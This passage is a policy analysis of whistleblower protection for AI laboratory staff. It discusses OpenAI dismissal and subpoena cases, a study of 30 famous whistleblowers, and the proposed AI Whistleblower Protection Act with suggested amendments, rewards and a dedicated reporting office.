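OpenAI dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Nobody outside the company knew at the time what they were accused of leaking, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a document on safety with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything he thought sensitive.

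He had also sent board members his memo on the company's weak security. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024, he said the company had told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than just warning him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, the memo was a contributing factor in his dismissal, and OpenAI could hardly argue that it would have dismissed him without it. But he might still have lost in court. SB 53 did not exist in 2024, and section 1102.5 would have protected the memo only if he had reasonable cause to believe that the poor security broke a law. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* points to another possible source of friction, since he appears not to have signed the November 2023 letter in which 95% of staff demanded Altman's return. Even if that counted against him,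 whistleblower law does not protect a refusal to support the chief executive.

### The executive who opposed a product

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would allow sexual content, and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues cite the case as an example of how hard retaliation is to prove.

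OpenAI would have a better defence if the male employee complained before she objected to the product. If he complained afterwards, her lawyer would want to know whether anyone had encouraged him. A court would also compare her punishment with how OpenAI treated other managers accused of similar conduct. Without those facts, the short time between her objection and her dismissal is a reason to investigate but is not enough to show what caused the dismissal.

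### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

Companies can also put pressure on critics they don't employ. In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the small group Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53, wrote that a sheriff's deputy delivered one to his home during dinner. He said OpenAI was demanding his private messages about the bill.

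OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position and that the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding Encode. Calvin denied that Musk was. A defendant can reasonably ask who is funding a campaign connected with a lawsuit against it, but it is less clear why OpenAI needed messages about a state safety bill to find out. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas while still working there.

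Whistleblower laws do little for these groups, because OpenAI was not their employer. They can ask a judge to narrow or cancel a subpoena, but a small nonprofit has to pay a lawyer to do so. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, another recipient, said the subpoena had made it difficult for his group to get insurance. A subpoena for a group's correspondence could also expose an employee who had asked the group for help. This is a good reason for an insider to take confidential facts to a lawyer, whose conversations with clients are much harder to obtain.

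### When retaliation is a crime

Retaliation is normally a civil matter, but some forms are crimes. Section 1513(e) of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to intentionally harm someone, including by interfering with their job, for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal crime. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Congress added the provision through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but it applies to any employer, including a private laboratory.

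The provision covers only information about a federal offence given to a federal officer. A report to METR or to California's Attorney General would not count, nor would a warning about a dangerous but lawful model. An employee who told the FBI that managers were hiding evidence of a hack would be more likely to be covered. Prosecutors must also prove intent to retaliate beyond reasonable doubt, and a whistleblower can't make them bring a case.

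Other federal criminal laws cover attempts to stop someone from speaking. A manager who threatens an employee to keep her from testifying to Congress, or from telling a federal officer about a crime, could face up to 20 years in prison. California treats a violation of section 1102.5 as a misdemeanour, but a company can be fined at most $5,000.

Section 1513(e) would apply only if the three had given information to federal law enforcement, and no public account of the October dismissals says that they had.

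### What 30 famous cases can show

Individual disputes show little about how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation, but Beri and Baker's study of 30 cases gives a wider view. They took the cases from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on a typical case, using interviews, press reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and what happened.

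| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harassment | 27–37% |
| Unfairly lost their job | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Saw their career benefit | 17–30% |
| Had at least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

For retaliation, 17 people definitely suffered it and the records for three others were unclear, which is why the table gives a range.

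Moral motives were seldom the only ones. At least a third of the whistleblowers also appeared to hold a grudge, and at least 27% had some financial motive. Whistleblowers and sympathetic reporters have reason to emphasise noble motives, so the researchers compared several accounts of each case. They also cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, whose main motives were integrity, justice and altruism. A company's lawyers will probably bring up a grudge, though it doesn't make the report false.

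Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. The true share of whistleblowers who do so is probably higher, because anonymous sources make less memorable stories and are less likely to appear on lists of famous whistleblowers. All four obtained anonymity at first, but two later lost it. The researchers think distress may have led some people to neglect this protection. In the pharmaceutical study, half of the whistleblowers reported health problems caused by stress, such as panic attacks and insomnia.

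The same bias could greatly inflate the figure for retaliation. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 200 of them suffer retaliation. If one in ten of those 200 becomes famous, but only one in 50 of the other 800 does, the lists will contain 20 people who suffered retaliation and 16 who didn't. Retaliation would then appear in 56% of the famous cases, although the true rate is 20%. These invented numbers show how a figure like Beri and Baker's could arise even if most whistleblowers suffered no retaliation.

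The bias may not all run in one direction, because some people whose warnings failed, and who therefore never reached the lists, may also have suffered badly. The sample is also so small that, even if it fairly represented all whistleblowers, 17 cases out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

Laboratory staff differ from these whistleblowers in ways that could raise or lower their risk. The average person in the sample was 45, and most worked for organisations with more than 10,000 employees. Over 40% of the cases involved governments, and a fifth came from the intelligence community. AI researchers are often younger and can find another job more easily, but they may have far more money tied up in their employer's shares. All the cases date from 2020 or earlier, so they provide no evidence of how well SB 53 works.

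The 57% to 67% range therefore isn't a reliable estimate of a laboratory employee's chance of retaliation. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many people at the laboratories raised concerns, including those who did so quietly, and what happened to each of them over the next few years, but the companies hold most of those records.

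## Proposals to strengthen protection, and the arguments for and against

The leading American proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that would protect people in any state who report AI dangers. Two advocacy groups that support the bill have suggested a dozen amendments. Other proposals would create a government office for AI whistleblowers or pay them rewards.

### What the bill covers

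The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer engaged in commerce, whatever its revenue or computing power. It would protect a nurse who reports a dangerous AI diagnostic system at her hospital as well as a tester who reports a dangerous system at an AI laboratory.

They could report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise obtain AI technology at or above the state of the art. A violation is either of these:

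- a breach of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The definition of the first kind of violation could be broader than its drafters intended. Read literally, it might cover tax fraud that a company's accountants committed using an AI system. A court might require a closer connection with AI, but a tighter definition would avoid the dispute.

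The employee could report to the US Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, she could tell her supervisor or anyone she reasonably believes can investigate or stop the problem. The bill doesn't mention journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a whistleblower would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the requirement as good faith, but the bill requires a reasonable belief, which is stricter. The bill also covers only lawful acts, so a whistleblower who broke into a colleague's account to get evidence could lose its protection.

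A company could not use a contract to take these rights away from an employee or to force her into arbitration before she sought relief. The ban on retaliation would also cover the terms of "post-employment", so a former employee might have a claim if the company shut her out of a share sale because she had written to Congress.

### Deadlines and remedies

An employee who suffered retaliation would first have to complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, and she had not delayed the case in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

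The bill allows six years to file a lawsuit, but a complaint must come first. For that complaint, the bill borrows a procedure that Congress created for airline workers, which allows only 90 days. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives the bill's time limit as six years, which could mislead someone who relied on it. If the bill were law, a tester dismissed on 3 March 2027 would probably have until 1 June to complain. She could then sue from late November, but if she did nothing until 2028, she would probably have no claim.

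The time limits for the lawsuit are also unclear. The bill rules out a lawsuit more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the employee knew or should have known the relevant facts. It also sets an absolute limit of ten years, which would be pointless if nobody could sue after six. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), the analysis that proposes the dozen amendments, assumes that the later of the two dates applies. That would explain the ten-year limit, but the bill doesn't state it. Congress could fix both problems by writing a longer deadline for the complaint into the bill and stating which date controls the lawsuit.

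If the employee won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. Gitau and colleagues also want temporary relief, so that she could keep her job while the case continued. The airline procedure already partly provides this, because the Labor Department can order reinstatement once its investigators find reasonable cause. However, some federal courts have refused to enforce these preliminary orders, so giving judges explicit power to enforce them would help.

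### Progress in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. Grassley's office reports in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. The House version has a Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, who has also written much broader AI legislation.

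In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons tried another route, proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate has not begun debating that bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that a vote to start debate failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July. Democrats voted against it, and their leader cited military action involving Iran and the bill's overall cost, so the vote is not evidence of how senators view whistleblower protection.

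*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that by mid-September, Congress had almost no time left to act on AI before the midterm elections. Late that month, Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that skips the usual debate and recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Legal 500 describes the bill as still pending on 5 November and does not identify an objector. Without a recorded vote, nobody outside the Senate can tell how many senators oppose the bill.

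Negotiators could still add the amendment to a compromise defence bill. If they don't, and the bill itself has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats. That is four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, so Republican sponsors will still matter.

### Dangers that break no law

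The bill's most important feature is its protection for warnings about dangers that break no law, because few federal laws limit what a frontier model may do. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of deaths and no list of causes. It could therefore protect warnings about a model that helps people make conventional explosives, or a chatbot that worsens the delusions of many separate users.

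Companies may reply that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague, especially in a field where experts disagree about what is dangerous. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used the phrase for decades to protect government employees. Courts applying it consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. This gives a tester some guidance, though most earlier cases involved more familiar hazards than a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster.

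Unlike the older law, the bill also requires that the company failed to respond appropriately. Gitau and colleagues want to delete this condition. They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that courts could take years to settle what "appropriately" means. A company could also defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial.

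The first argument is somewhat overstated. An employee would only need to reasonably believe that the company had failed to respond, so she could be wrong and still be protected. The condition is also sensible, because without it the bill might protect an employee who reported a danger that her company had already found, disclosed and largely fixed.

But the condition would most harm an employee who speaks up early. Suppose a tester finds a dangerous result on Monday, tells her manager on Tuesday and loses her access to the model on Wednesday. The company had not had time to respond when she made her report, so its lawyers could argue that she had described a danger but not an AI violation. Her claim would be stronger if she had waited a month while her managers did nothing. The law should not reward that delay, so Congress should either delete the condition or exempt reports made inside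 the company.

The condition would matter less in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI executives had already set aside a security warning from two employees. Either employee could then have written to Congress about both a danger and a poor response to it.

### Outside evaluators

The bill does not clearly protect someone who works for an evaluation organisation from the laboratory whose model she tests. It defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work, and laboratories often work with evaluators through unpaid partnerships. Her own organisation could not dismiss her for reporting the laboratory to a regulator, but the laboratory could demand her removal from the project.

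Gitau and colleagues propose an amendment that would protect anyone to whom a company has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. It would also bar any company from retaliating against such a person if a contract let the company influence that person's work. They cite earlier laws that Congress had to widen, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that act failed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress later extended the act to subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it also covered employees of a listed company's contractors.

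The proposal would probably lead laboratories to share less. An evaluator with no right to test a model depends on the company's goodwill, and a company that feared a lawsuit whenever it ended a partnership might start fewer. The proposed wording is also broad enough to cover a bank that tries out an unreleased model under a customer agreement.

Ganz and Koch suggest a narrower definition that covers third parties who help to assess, manage or address critical risks, along with their employees. This is the better definition because it includes safety evaluators and leaves out ordinary customers. Laws that require outside audits, such as the one Illinois will apply from 2028, would also help, since a laboratory could not avoid whistleblowers by refusing all evaluators.

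### Breaches of state law

The bill would protect reports of federal offences, but states have written most of the binding AI rules. Suppose a contractor in Texas learns that a Californian laboratory has ignored its safety framework. That breaches SB 53 but may not breach any federal law, and California's whistleblower rules probably don't cover him. The bill would then protect him only if he could show that he reasonably believed the company had failed to respond to a substantial danger.

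Gitau and colleagues would also protect reports of breaches of state AI laws, and would name state regulators and attorneys general as recipients. They accept that this would complicate a federal statute, because Labor Department officials would have to deal with rules from several states and a state legislature could widen a federal right by passing a new AI law. But the officials would usually have to decide only whether the employee reasonably believed the company had broken the state law, not whether it had. The amendment also covers only AI laws, so the complication seems worth accepting.

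If Congress replaced the state frontier safety laws with federal duties, a company that broke those duties would break federal law, and Grassley's bill would protect people who reported it. In June 2026, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which includes its own whistleblower protections. They later split it into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports, citing Trahan's office, that one of these, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal duties. Trahan has since been reworking the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws and allows stricter ones.

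A bill that removed state duties without replacing them would weaken whistleblower protection. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition of whistleblower groups asked Congress to pass Grassley's bill but to reject any override of state AI laws. It argued that the bill would fulfil its potential only if meaningful AI laws were also in place.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which the company has promised to revise, raised the same concern. If its override of state AI safety law covered SB 53's duties, employees in California would no longer be able to report breaches of them. Anyone judging a company's draft should therefore check which state duties it removes as well as what protections it offers whistleblowers.

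### Going public

Grassley's bill would not protect an employee who went to the press or posted her concerns online. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure in three situations:

- she has already reported the problem, inside or outside the company, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time
- she reasonably believes there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health
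- she reasonably believes that the normal channels would be useless, or would lead to retaliation or concealment of evidence

They present this right as an alternative to heavier regulation. Companies could develop AI with fewer rules set in advance, because staff could alert the public when a danger appeared. Without it, an employee whose report an agency ignores must either stay silent or lose all her protection.

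The proposal would let an employee go public after her own company failed to act, whereas the EU directive normally requires her to try an authority first. The third situation is very broad, since many whistleblowers have some reason to fear retaliation. The proposal excludes classified information, but the results of a laboratory's bioweapon test might not be classified.

A safer version would require whistleblowers to report to an authority first, except in an emergency or where the authority is compromised. It would also protect the disclosure of only those details that the public needs. For example, it would protect a tester who announced that a company had released a model that failed its bioweapon test, but not one who published the prompts.

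### Fines, shares and visas

Under Grassley's bill, a company that punished a whistleblower would have to compensate that person but would pay no fine. Double back pay would be worth much less if the court didn't count shares. Suppose an Anthropic engineer on the median pay of about $557,000, around half of it in shares, is out of work for a year. She would receive about $1.1 million if the court counted her shares, and about half that if it counted only her cash salary.

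Courts also normally subtract from back pay whatever a dismissed employee earns elsewhere. An engineer who found an equally well-paid job after a month would have only one month's pay to double, an amount the company might barely notice. She could still claim other damages, such as the loss of shares that were about to vest, but Gitau and colleagues regard the law on unvested shares as unsettled and want the bill to name equity explicitly. A private company's shares have no market price, however, and their value may rise or fall sharply during a long case. Congress could deal with this by setting a valuation date.

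To deter large companies, Gitau and colleagues would let the Labor Department fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and an individual up to $10,000. A company with revenue of $40 billion could therefore owe up to $400 million for demoting one tester. The company would get a hearing first, but the amendment doesn't specify how officials should set the amount. It should require officials to consider how serious the danger was, how badly the employee suffered and whether the company had done this before.

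A prison sentence is harder to justify. The draft by Gitau and colleagues would make deliberate retaliation punishable by up to a year in prison, or five years if the whistleblower had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Most safety warnings at a laboratory would count as such disclosures. Gitau and colleagues expect few prosecutions and hope the threat will influence managers, who might otherwise treat compensation as a business expense. But managers could not know exactly what the new law prohibited until courts had interpreted it, so fines on the company are a better first step.

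Two other amendments would help employees more directly. One would create a presumption of retaliation if the company punished someone within 90 days of a report, as California law already does. The other would protect people on work visas, who can lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs. If an employee produced documents showing her disclosure and the company's later action, the government would have to let her stay and work for up to two years, with extensions while her case continued.

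Someone about to lose a visa might make a weak report to gain time, but officials could reject a claim that lacked evidence. Without the amendment, many of the people who build frontier models would still have a very strong reason to keep quiet. The amendment is modeled on the POWER Act, which is itself only a proposal, so Congress would be trying something new.

Grassley's bill would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a protected report, but it would not clearly forbid the company from including an intimidating clause in the agreement. To fix this, Gitau and colleagues would also amend the bill to copy the SEC's rule against impeding reports. The case for this change is very good, because honest companies would only have to edit their contracts, and employees could understand their rights without hiring a lawyer.

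### Trade secrets and foreign rivals

A company can reasonably worry that an official will mishandle its secrets. Federal officials commit a crime if they reveal trade secrets without authority, but members of Congress have constitutional immunity for what they say in debates and hearings. Any of the 535 voting members could receive a report under Grassley's bill, which has no rules on how they should store it or whom they may tell. Congress could reduce the risk by naming a few trained staff to receive technical reports.

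The bill would protect a tester's job, but it doesn't expressly protect her from a trade secrets lawsuit. The existing federal immunity covers confidential reports about suspected breaches of law, but not warnings about dangers that break no law. Ganz and Koch recommend immunity from civil and criminal liability for every protected disclosure, but that immunity should cover only information the recipient needs.

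Another worry is that more disclosure would help China or another rival catch up. Grassley's bill partly addresses this by protecting people who report security lapses. Someone who warned the FBI that a foreign government could copy a laboratory's weights would be trying to keep the technology in the country. In an announcement from Senator Chris Coons's office (2025), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called transparency about AI a national security imperative.

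The bill gives nobody a new power to stop a model. Reports could still slow American companies if regulators used another law to delay releases, or if a company decided that the employee was right and delayed a release itself.

Congress still needs to reconcile its whistleblower and security bills. In September 2026, two senators proposed requiring the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report suspected theft and other security incidents. Suppliers would have 72 hours to report an acute risk to national security (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). A company could misuse this rule by describing an employee's confidential report to Congress as a leak. An explicit exception for protected disclosures would prevent this without weakening the duty to report real thefts.

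### Mistaken and malicious reports

Some reports will be wrong. A tester may misread a result, or see one alarming experiment without knowing that colleagues have already fixed the problem. The company then has to answer officials' questions, and a manager may come under suspicion for something that never happened. But protecting only people who turn out to be right would be worse, because an employee usually can't be certain before she reports.

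An employee might also use the law to avoid a deserved dismissal. Suppose an engineer with poor reviews expects to lose his job in April and reports a trivial security lapse in March. If Congress adopted the 90-day presumption, the company would have to explain his dismissal, which it could do with reviews written before his report. It would have more trouble if his manager had never recorded any problems with his work, so the presumption would give companies a reason to keep honest records.

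Knowingly lying to federal officials is already a crime, and a reasonable-belief standard does not protect an employee who knows her report is false. Under the airline procedure, the Labor Department can also order an employee who brings a frivolous or dishonest retaliation complaint to pay up to $1,000 of the company's legal fees. That is too little to deter a well-paid engineer, but a much larger sum might deter honest people with uncertain cases.

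Ganz and Koch would protect whistleblowers whatever their motives. This is sensible, because an employee with a grudge can still be right about a danger. Investigators should respond to a grudge by checking the employee's evidence more carefully.

### Whether companies would tell staff less

Stronger protection against retaliation could make a laboratory less safe if executives respond by keeping dangerous results within a small group or discussing them only in person. Fewer people would then have anything to report or be able to spot mistakes.

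A law against retaliation addresses this objection less well than the other general objections, because restricting access to information is not in itself retaliation. Nobody has measured how large the effect would be. Laboratories already have reasons to restrict access, especially after the thefts and break-ins of recent years, so it would be hard to tell how much of the restriction a whistleblower law had caused. Restricting access can also slow their own research, since learning of one team's failed test may save another team months of work. Poor records can also hurt a company in court, where it has to prove that it had a legitimate reason for dismissing someone.

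Lawmakers could limit the problem by requiring laboratories to show safety staff the results of dangerous-capability tests and the reasons for release decisions. Without some duty like this, staff may no longer learn about the things that better protection would give them a right to report.

### Audits and existing laws

Independent audits of a laboratory may make whistleblower protection look unnecessary. The draft Great American AI Act would have required the largest frontier developers to undergo two outside audits a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the bill's rules, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

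Auditors depend on what the company shows them. An employee may know that managers omitted a failed test from the audit file or changed a model after the auditors left. According to figures Ganz and Koch cite, whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries and internal audits uncover 16.5%. These percentages cover only detected fraud, and outside audits of AI models might work better or worse than internal audits of accounts. Still, the figures suggest that employees notice things auditors miss. An audit can also help whistleblowers, who can point to specific false statements in it.

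A new federal law would overlap with existing protections for staff at listed laboratories who report securities fraud and for staff in New York who report serious dangers to the public. A company might therefore face claims in several places over one dismissal. But an engineer outside California's safety teams, or a contractor in a state with weak laws, may have no protection. Congress could keep the state rights, as Ganz and Koch recommend, and still prevent anyone from collecting twice for the same lost pay.

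### A dedicated office

A law against retaliation doesn't guarantee that anyone will read a report, understand it or act on it. Grassley's bill creates no agency and sets no deadline for a reply. Ganz and Koch think an agency with the power to act is as important as protection. They argue that people stay silent mainly because they expect nothing to happen. They want agencies to have technical AI expertise, accept anonymous reports, meet deadlines for replies, and publish statistics on the cases they receive and their outcomes.

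Beri and Baker wrote their study of 30 whistleblowers with an AI whistleblower office in mind. Because many people report internally first, an office that waited for formal complaints would often hear from employees whose managers already knew they had raised concerns. The office would need to advise people before their first report, help them plan for losing their anonymity, and give practical help to those too distressed to protect themselves.

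An office could give an employee confidential advice, check her claim with technical experts and pass it to an agency with the power to investigate. If it received 200 reports a year and spent an average of 40 hours on each, the work would take 8,000 hours, or about five people working full-time. The office would also need lawyers, security staff and experts on call for difficult cases, but it could still be smaller than a single team at a laboratory.

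However, a central office would hold the secrets of several laboratories, making it a target for foreign spies. A government could also appoint a director who ignored complaints about friendly companies. The office could reduce the first risk by inspecting hazardous material at the laboratory and keeping only short summaries. Congress could reduce the second by giving the director a fixed term and requiring reports to committee members from both parties. Employees should keep the right to take complaints elsewhere, including to a state attorney general, in case the office fails.

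Such an office might receive too few good reports to justify its cost. The government could test this by starting with a small unit inside an existing agency and publishing figures on the reports it receives for two or three years. New York's new AI enforcement unit could provide some early evidence, although its main task is to enforce the law.

### Rewards

Grassley's bill would not pay people for information. The SEC runs the best-known American reward scheme, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Rewards can cover the legal fees and lost income that compensation often doesn't, and they give lawyers a reason to take difficult cases.

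The same percentages would produce very different rewards under different AI laws:

| Penalty | 10% reward | 30% reward |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's maximum for one violation: $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| 30 days at the Great American AI Act draft's maximum rate: $30 million | $3 million | $9 million |
| 1% of revenue at a company with $40 billion in revenue: $400 million | $40 million | $120 million |

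SB 53's penalties are too small for this kind of scheme. The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, so a reward of 10% to 30% would be only 5% to 15% of the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he left OpenAI. If California also copied the SEC's threshold, which requires penalties above $1 million, a whistleblower who reported a single violation would receive nothing. For a reward to match what Kokotajlo risked, the fine would have to be about $6.7 million at 30%, or $20 million at 10%.

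The expected reward is even smaller. If an employee thought her report had a one in five chance of leading to the maximum fine under SB 53, her expected reward would be $20,000 to $60,000, and she might wait years for the money.

An employee who could earn $120 million from a very large penalty might exaggerate a danger, or might say nothing while a small breach grew. Capping rewards would help, as would paying a smaller share to people who delayed reporting without good reason.

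Some laboratory staff may already qualify for a reward. Legal 500 points to the False Claims Act, which lets people sue on the government's behalf over fraud that costs it money. The government can recover three times its loss, and a successful whistleblower usually gets 15% to 30% of the recovery. The Vanguard USA reports that four frontier laboratories won Pentagon contracts in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. If one of them lied about a safety test to win payments and the lie cost the government $20 million, the recovery could reach $60 million and the whistleblower's share $9 million to $18 million. The whistleblower would have to prove that the false statement mattered to the government's decision to pay.

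A reward scheme based on fines would not reward anyone for warning about a lawful danger. A tester might prevent a catastrophe by persuading a company to withdraw a model that could help terrorists, yet there might be no fine. A public fund would suit her better, because it could replace part of the salary and shares she had lost whether or not the company had broken the law. Paying ten people a year an average of $500,000 each would cost $5 million, half the annual budget of the federal centre that tests frontier models.
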